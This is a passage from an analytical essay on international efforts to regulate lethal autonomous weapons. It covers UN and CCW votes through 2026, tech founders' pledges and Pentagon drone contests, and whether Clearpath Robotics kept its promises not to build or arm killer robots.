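Supporters of a treaty then took the issue to the UN General Assembly as well, where a majority can pass a resolution but cannot bind anyone with it. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons with 152 votes in favour, the figure in *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. A year later the vote was 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions, and the United Nations recorded Belarus, North Korea and Russia as the three opponents. That resolution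 set up talks in New York for 2025, which were the first to include all states, as the Campaign explained in Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). (The Campaign has shortened its name to Stop Killer Robots.)

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The resolution called on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations. Support had barely changed, but opposition had doubled. In autumn 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and votes before the full Assembly, backed another resolution with 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The comparable committee votes had 161 in favour in 2024 and 156 in 2025.

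UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching treaty negotiations, and the CCW seemed to be making progress. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that on 5 September, after Dutch-led talks, 128 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons. Campaigners were already accusing the leading countries of stalling.

The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Guterres, in a video message, asked the delegates to move towards a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, by Stop Killer Robots' count in *98 States support a legally binding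 instrument on autonomous weapons*.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened. Most states had wanted to "negotiate" a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, someone had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed to understand, and later "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on Saturday, the draft still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone an hour and a half later. The final text has states "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and leaves the instrument's legal status open.

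Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and the drafting took place behind closed doors, so his account depends partly on what delegates told him. In his headline, he blames Russia and the United States equally, but the refusals he describes on the last night were Russia's, and the American part in them is less clear. Other reports agree with him on the outcome. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also describes two more years of discussion with no commitment to binding rules, and in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) negotiators defended the deal as better than nothing. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a "significant achievement" while admitting the glass might be half empty.

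A commenter on Løvold's article named Paul Hannon, presumably the Mines Action Canada campaigner who had spoken about Clearpath's risks in 2014, wrote that the CCW had achieved nothing of substance since 1995 and that a treaty would have to be negotiated elsewhere. The first claim is a little unfair, because members adopted the protocol on explosive remnants of war in 2003. But his conclusion follows, because although more than 150 governments will vote for a resolution, any one CCW member can block a treaty there. A separate treaty could go ahead without Russia or the United States, but it would not bind them.

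Measured against the press release, the founders' effort failed, since there is no ban and no agreement to negotiate one. It is less clear that states refused what the founders requested in the letter, because an optional instrument might count as "a way to protect us". States have not prevented the arms race that the founders feared. Deen describes a growing deployment of autonomous weapons, particularly drones, in Ukraine and several other wars. According to ABC News, activists say that drones able to strike targets independently have been used in some conflicts, though not yet widely.

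Any estimate of the letter's contribution to these developments is mostly guesswork. It won headlines and reached at least one legislature, since it appears among the Dutch parliament's papers. It also made it harder to claim that the robotics industry as a whole opposed regulation. But the decision to hold formal talks came before the letter. The first General Assembly resolution came more than six years after it, and by then states, the UN secretary-general and the Campaign had all been pressing for rules. Walsh believed that the 2015 letter had helped to start the formal talks. It may have, although the CCW had already held two informal meetings on the subject before that letter appeared. Nobody has traced a government's change of position to either letter.

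### What the signatories' companies did next

Musk signed as founder of SpaceX and co-founder of Tesla. In February 2026, Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* reported that SpaceX and its AI subsidiary xAI were competing to produce autonomous drone swarms that obey spoken commands. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter and noted that Musk had earlier opposed making "new tools for killing people". The prize is $100 million. One of the two bodies running the contest, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, partly continues an earlier programme to produce thousands of autonomous single-use drones, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*.

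The letter contained no promises, so Musk did not break one. It's unclear whether the swarms would be lethal autonomous weapons. That depends on whether a commander makes the final decision, for example by telling the drones which vehicle to destroy, or gives them a broad order such as clearing a valley and leaves them to make most of the decisions about whom to kill. If the drones make most of those decisions, SpaceX will have helped to build the kind of weapon that Musk, its founder, warned the UN about.

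A defender of Musk could say that he asked for rules that would bind everyone, that governments failed to agree on any, and that staying out would only leave the work to a competitor. It is consistent to want a law and not obey it alone before it exists. Gariepy also thought that companies could not stop these weapons by themselves, but he still concluded that Clearpath should refuse the work. Musk's conduct fits the text of the letter but is hard to reconcile with its talk of special responsibility.

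DeepMind's case is different because Google owned the company in 2017 and did not sign the letter. Suleyman and Hassabis could speak as founders but could not commit their parent company. After employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, Google adopted AI principles in June 2018 that ruled out weapons whose main purpose was to injure people. This went further than the founders' letter and Clearpath's pledge because it also covered weapons that a human fires.

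In February 2025 Google removed that exclusion, abandoning a promise it had made in 2018. Suleyman had left Google by then. Hassabis defended the new principles in a company blog post written with James Manyika, a Google executive, arguing that democracies should lead in developing AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. Hassabis can still say that he wants states to prevent an arms race, but the need for one's own side to lead is a common justification for joining one.

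Google then entered the same drone contest as SpaceX, and its submission was successful. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026), citing people briefed on the matter, reported that Google told the government on 11 February 2026 that it was withdrawing. The decision followed an internal ethics review. A year after Google dropped its written rule against weapons, somebody inside the company could still stop such a project, but without the rule the next review could just as easily approve one.

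## Has Clearpath kept its pledge?

As far as outsiders can tell, Clearpath has never built a lethal autonomous weapon. It is harder to tell whether it has helped others build one, because it sells general-purpose vehicles to armies, arms manufacturers and hundreds of universities, and cannot monitor how all of them use the vehicles. Its public campaigning for a ban has faded, although it never promised to continue. Nearly all the evidence comes from Clearpath, Gariepy or satisfied customers such as the US Army, none of whom would be eager to publicise a breach.

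A web search found no contract or weapons test that would break the 2014 pledge. A proper audit would also have to check the US government's contract databases, and even that might not be conclusive, because procurement records can be very brief. One Canadian example is *W7701-227516 Agile Robotic Platform*, a notice on CanadaBuys, the federal government's procurement site. Defence Research and Development Canada, the military's research agency, bought the platform from Clearpath for 338,988.84 Canadian dollars, under a contract that ran from June 2022 to June 2024. Clearpath won the contract in open bidding on the lowest price. The notice classes the purchase as laboratory and measuring equipment, which suggests research, but doesn't specify what the researchers did with the robot.

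### Robots for army laboratories

Gariepy has been open about having military customers. In his Waterloo talk, according to Communitech, he said Clearpath had worked with defence companies including Northrop Grumman and General Dynamics, and with, "I believe, all branches of the American and Canadian Forces". Both companies make weapons, and he didn't say what they wanted from Clearpath.

More is known about the US Army Research Laboratory, which used Clearpath's vehicles to study how robots can navigate open country. Clearpath Robotics' *Husky Used in Army’s Autonomous Outdoor Terrain Classification* describes a project led by the computer engineer David Baran. A robot that steers by camera has to learn which parts of an image are path and which are vegetation. Usually, a person teaches it by outlining and labelling each region separately, which is slow. Baran's algorithm first groups similar-looking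 patches so that an operator can label a whole group at once. The robot then weighs the difficulty and risk of crossing each kind of ground, and keeps to a trail even where cutting across a field would be shorter. Baran compared the two methods' errors by running the old one on one Husky and the new one on another.

Other projects were more plainly meant for the battlefield. The same laboratory wanted a robot that would learn quickly, depend little on humans and go into dangerous places ahead of the troops as an "initial investigator", according to Clearpath Robotics' *Developing a reliable teammate for soldiers using Husky UGV* (2018). The photograph in the U.S. Army's *Army research tackles tough terrain for Soldier-robot teams* (2019) shows a soldier posing with a Husky that belonged to a ten-year research alliance on robot teammates. Army researchers also worked with Texas A&M on RELLIS-3D,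 an off-road dataset they recorded from a Clearpath ground vehicle called the Warthog. The U.S. Army's *Research advances autonomous off-road navigation* explains that a vehicle that relies only on laser scanning lacks a higher-level understanding of its surroundings that could help it plan a route.

None of these accounts mentions a weapon or the selection of targets, and the work fits the logistics and reconnaissance that Gariepy's 2014 letter allowed. But an army that has taught a Husky to cross a field can put the same software into an armed vehicle. In a hypothetical case he discussed in Geneva, Gariepy refused even to help a client keep an autonomous tank from running people over, but that client had told him what the tank was for. The distinction is reasonable, since Clearpath could hardly sell to an army without it, but it gives a supplier a reason not to ask how its products will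 be used.

Clearpath accepted a stricter standard on 18 July 2018, when the Future of Life Institute (2018) announced a new pledge in Stockholm with the backing of more than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals. Clearpath and OTTO Motors signed as an organisation and Gariepy signed as an individual. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*, signatories promise to take no part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons, and to give such work no support. Clearpath's written promise in 2014 had covered only manufacture. (Musk signed too, so his companies' entry in the Pentagon's drone contest is harder to square with this pledge than with the founders' letter.)

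Whether Clearpath has kept its pledge depends on what counts as support. If support includes selling an unarmed vehicle to a laboratory whose findings are later used in a weapon, Clearpath cannot know whether it has complied. If support requires the supplier to know about the weapon, there is no sign that Clearpath has broken the pledge. The second reading makes more sense because the signatories include University College London and Google DeepMind, which publish research that anyone can use, including weapons makers.

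### The armed robot in the photographs

Gariepy himself gave the most awkward evidence, in the same Waterloo talk, which the disarmament group Project Ploughshares had organised. He said he had been shown pictures of Clearpath's robots fitted with automatic weapons. Clearpath had sold the robot in the picture to a university, which he believed had lent it to a private company. "We had no control over this," he said. Communitech's article about the talk is undated, but it describes a local conference held "last May" and its June 2019 edition as still to come, so he must have spoken between June 2018 and June 2019.

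Gariepy named neither the university nor the company, and nobody else seems to have reported the case. An "automatic" gun is one that keeps firing while the trigger is held, so the word leaves open whether a person or the robot was firing it. By Gariepy's definition, the machine was a killer robot of the kind he had campaigned against only if it chose its own targets, not if a person fired the gun by remote control. Clearpath didn't break its promise in either case, because by his account it had no part in arming the robot. A web search finds no other armed Clearpath robot, but others may have gone unreported, since this one is publicly known only because Gariepy talked about it.

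He told the story to answer people who thought that Clearpath shouldn't sell to defence contractors. He was right that such a rule would not have helped, since the buyer was one of Clearpath's roughly 500 university customers. Any rule based on who the customer is has the same problem, because a university may have no interest in weapons when it orders a robot and still pass it to someone who does.

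Gariepy also argued that Clearpath's public stance deters militaries and defence firms that want autonomous weapons. They "self-select", he said, because they know that Clearpath would refuse them follow-up contracts and technical support. This is plausible for an army, which would be foolish to build a weapon on a vehicle whose maker won't service it. It is much less plausible for a company that borrows one robot for a demonstration and returns it. Clearpath also can't refuse to support a weapon unless it knows about it. The claim is almost impossible to check, because nobody can count the orders that customers decided not to place.

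A contract could help enforce the pledge where reputation cannot. Clearpath Robotics' *Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020), which date from after the talk, contain no clause about weapons, but they let Clearpath refuse customers, demand full details of how and where a customer will use the product, and cancel the sale if the customer fails to provide a satisfactory statement. The first two rights appear in a section on export controls, and the third is in the same sentence as a right concerning denied export permits. Clearpath may therefore have written all three mainly to comply with export law, but it could use them to screen out weapons makers.

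The terms would have done little about the robot in the photographs. A buyer who resells a robot without Clearpath's consent loses the warranty, but the university had apparently lent its robot, and the warranty lasts only a year. The terms also make the written contract the entire agreement, so Clearpath would have trouble enforcing an assurance that a buyer gave a salesperson over the phone.

Boston Dynamics' *An ethical approach to mobile robots in our communities* shows that a robot maker can go further. The company's terms of sale prohibit customers from using its products as weapons, to enable weapons, or to harm or intimidate any person or animal. A clause like this doesn't physically stop anyone from bolting a gun to a robot, and it may not bind a borrower who never signed it. But a university that had signed one would have had good reason to ask what the borrower planned, and the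 manufacturer would have had grounds for a complaint. Clearpath could have added such a clause at almost no cost, and it is odd that it had not done so six years after its pledge, though it may have done so since.

The Dutch peace organisation PAX had recommended such a clause in 2019. PAX's *Don't be evil?* examined the statements, policies and military contracts of 50 technology companies and ranked the companies by the risk that they would contribute to killer robots. An accompanying article, *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and the tech sector*, advised companies to commit publicly to not contributing to these weapons, have an ethics committee assess each project, consider the potential uses of everything they develop, and write a ban on use in lethal autonomous weapons into their contracts. It also advised them to tell employees what they are working on and let them discuss their concerns.

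Clearpath does well on the public commitment, which it made five years before PAX asked for one, and on staff discussion, at least at the time of the 2013 debate. Gariepy told Morley in 2015 that the company looked at the negative impact of its systems as well as the positive, which is a start on considering potential uses. There is no public evidence of an ethics committee or a formal review of each project, and the 2020 terms lack the contract clause. Other firms told PAX they had such procedures. Google reported more than 100 reviews, and the Russian company VisionLabs said it prohibited military applications in its contracts and monitored what its partners built. These accounts, like Clearpath's, come from the companies themselves, and Google later dropped its rule against weapons. A written procedure is no guarantee, but it would have given outsiders something specific to ask Clearpath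 about.

### What the pledge cost

If Gariepy's argument about self-selection is right, the pledge kept robots out of the wrong hands by driving weapons customers away, so it could not have done much good without losing Clearpath a good deal of revenue. In 2015 he expected the company to lose some of its military contracts eventually, but he has never publicly put a figure on any loss. The customers he listed in Waterloo suggest that the American and Canadian militaries did not hold the pledge against Clearpath.

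The gains are easier to see. Applicants for engineering jobs brought up the pledge, and the letter got a small company coverage around the world. Clearpath had 56 employees when it published the letter, about 80 when The New Atlantis met Gariepy the following April, and 100 by the time of Morley's interview later in 2015. The pledge can explain only some of that growth, because Clearpath had new financing and a growing industrial business and would have been hiring anyway. Rockwell Automation reportedly paid about 600 million US dollars for the company in 2023, according to Scott. That price makes it hard to argue that the pledge ruined the business, though it doesn't show that the pledge was profitable.

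A larger cost may be the sales Clearpath never made. Demand for military robots has grown enormously since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and a company that already made rugged ground vehicles might have done very well by arming them. The 2014 pledge would have allowed this if a person fired the weapon, but by the end of that year Clearpath had promised not to arm its vehicles.

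### A wider promise in 2022

In the months before October 2022, videos spread online of people strapping high-powered guns to commercial robots, some of them legged. Six manufacturers and developers, some of whose products appeared in the videos, responded with an open letter on 6 October. Boston Dynamics led the group, with Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath, Open Robotics and Unitree. *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots* (Crowe, 2022) reprinted the letter in full.

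The six promised not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software they develop for them, and not to support others in doing so. The promise covers both autonomous and remotely controlled robots. The 2014 pledge permitted a Husky with a remotely fired machine gun, but the 2022 one rules it out if a Husky counts as an advanced-mobility robot. The letter doesn't define the term, but Clearpath would have had little reason to sign if the definition excluded its best-known vehicle.

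In other respects the letter is narrower. Its promise covers only general-purpose robots, so it doesn't apply to a vehicle designed from the start as a weapon. The companies asked policymakers to prohibit misuse of their robots, but did not call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. They also wrote that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that states use to defend themselves and uphold their laws.

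That sentence could be a loophole, but probably not a large one. The companies declined to criticise the weapons that armies and police forces already have. They did not say they would arm their own robots for a government, and their promise has no exception for government customers. But the word "existing" is vague. A remotely controlled gun on a tracked vehicle is an existing technology, so a company that wanted to fit one to its own robot for an army could try to argue that the sentence covered it.

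The companies promised to review customers' intended applications "when possible", which is the promise most relevant to the photographs. This is close to the project review that PAX had recommended, but a company can decide for itself when a review is possible, and a review at the time of sale would not have caught a later loan. The companies also promised to explore technical features that might reduce the risk. Such features could in principle keep working after the robot changed hands, but the companies committed only to exploring them.

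Software is even harder to control. Open Robotics, the organisation behind the free robot software ROS, admitted in *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* that its permissive licences make it "difficult, if not impossible" to limit who uses its work for weapons. It could promise only to withhold its own labour and expertise. Huskies run ROS, so anyone who arms one can get much of the software it needs without asking Clearpath or anyone else.

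### Rockwell and the 2026 interview

Rockwell Automation completed its purchase of Clearpath, including the research division and OTTO Motors, on 2 October 2023, almost exactly a year after the 2022 letter (Rockwell Automation, 2023). Rockwell had not signed the 2014, 2018 or 2022 documents, and none of them mentions a future owner. They were public promises, not contracts, so nobody could have sued Clearpath over them even before the sale. Clearpath still trades under its own name, and critics could fairly hold it to what it signed, but Rockwell could change Clearpath's policy without breaking any promise of its own.

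Rockwell doesn't appear to have publicly adopted the pledges or dropped them. It presented the purchase mainly as a way to offer factories autonomous transport, so it has no obvious reason to go into weapons. Clearpath's military business has continued. In a profile for the Robotics Council from about 2025, "Clearpath Robotics by Rockwell Automation" still lists the military among its markets.

The campaigning had slowed well before the sale. Clearpath Robotics' website has only two posts labelled "killer robots", one from October 2014 and one from August 2017. Those posts are an incomplete record, since Gariepy was still campaigning when he gave the Waterloo talk. Clearpath belonged to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots by then, and he put the danger on a par with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But he asked that evening for "traceable, failsafe, human control", which is closer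 to the auditable fail-safes he had suggested in 2017 than to the ban he had demanded in 2014.

Gariepy's emphasis had moved further by April 2026, when Scott interviewed him for the Canadian technology site BetaKit. Scott read him his 2014 sentence about banning killer robots on an international scale and asked where he now stood on the militarization of robots. Gariepy said he supported military robots for logistics, search and rescue, reconnaissance and training, which is his 2014 list with training added. He said he also supported "even weaponized robots, to some degree", with reasonable controls and certification.

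This is compatible with the 2014 pledge but fits less well with the 2022 letter. It does not strictly contradict the letter, because Clearpath had promised not to arm its own general-purpose robots, and Gariepy could support weaponized robots that someone else designs for the purpose. But Clearpath and the other five signatories also urged all robotics developers and users to make a similar pledge, and warned that weaponized robots would damage public trust in the technology.

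He urged caution for familiar reasons. AI makes mistakes, he said, and if a tool can miscite an article, people should ask whether they want it deciding to use lethal force. He also insisted that a human must be accountable "at some point", so that nobody can blame a war crime on the system. He wanted that responsibility to stay with the military, which has the most experience in using force proportionately, and not pass to "some engineer who wrote some code 10 years ago". In 2017 he had cited the programmer's distance as an objection to the weapons themselves, but now he cited it as a reason to settle who is liable. As a robotics executive, he has an obvious interest in liability falling on the military instead of on engineers.

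When Scott asked where to draw the line on lethal force, Gariepy said that people use the question as a "political football", and that what matters most is a chain of accountability, certification, understanding and testing. He didn't mention his 2014 definition's requirement that a human make the final decision. Accountability is a weaker requirement, because a general can be accountable for a weapon that picks its own targets if the law says so. Certification and testing are also steps that a government takes with a weapon it intends to allow.

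He was firmer about large language models. The American AI company Anthropic had refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for fully autonomous weapons, and Gariepy said he personally agreed that its kind of technology should not be a key component of such weapons. He said that using a large language model for targeting decisions was "not the best way forward". His comments leave open what he would think of a targeting system built on more predictable software.

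In the published interview, Gariepy neither repeated nor withdrew his call for a ban, even when presented with his own words. BetaKit edited the conversation for length and clarity, so he may have said more than it printed. When Scott asked what kept him up at night, he answered that Canada had an opportunity to build a more secure country and was not moving fast enough.
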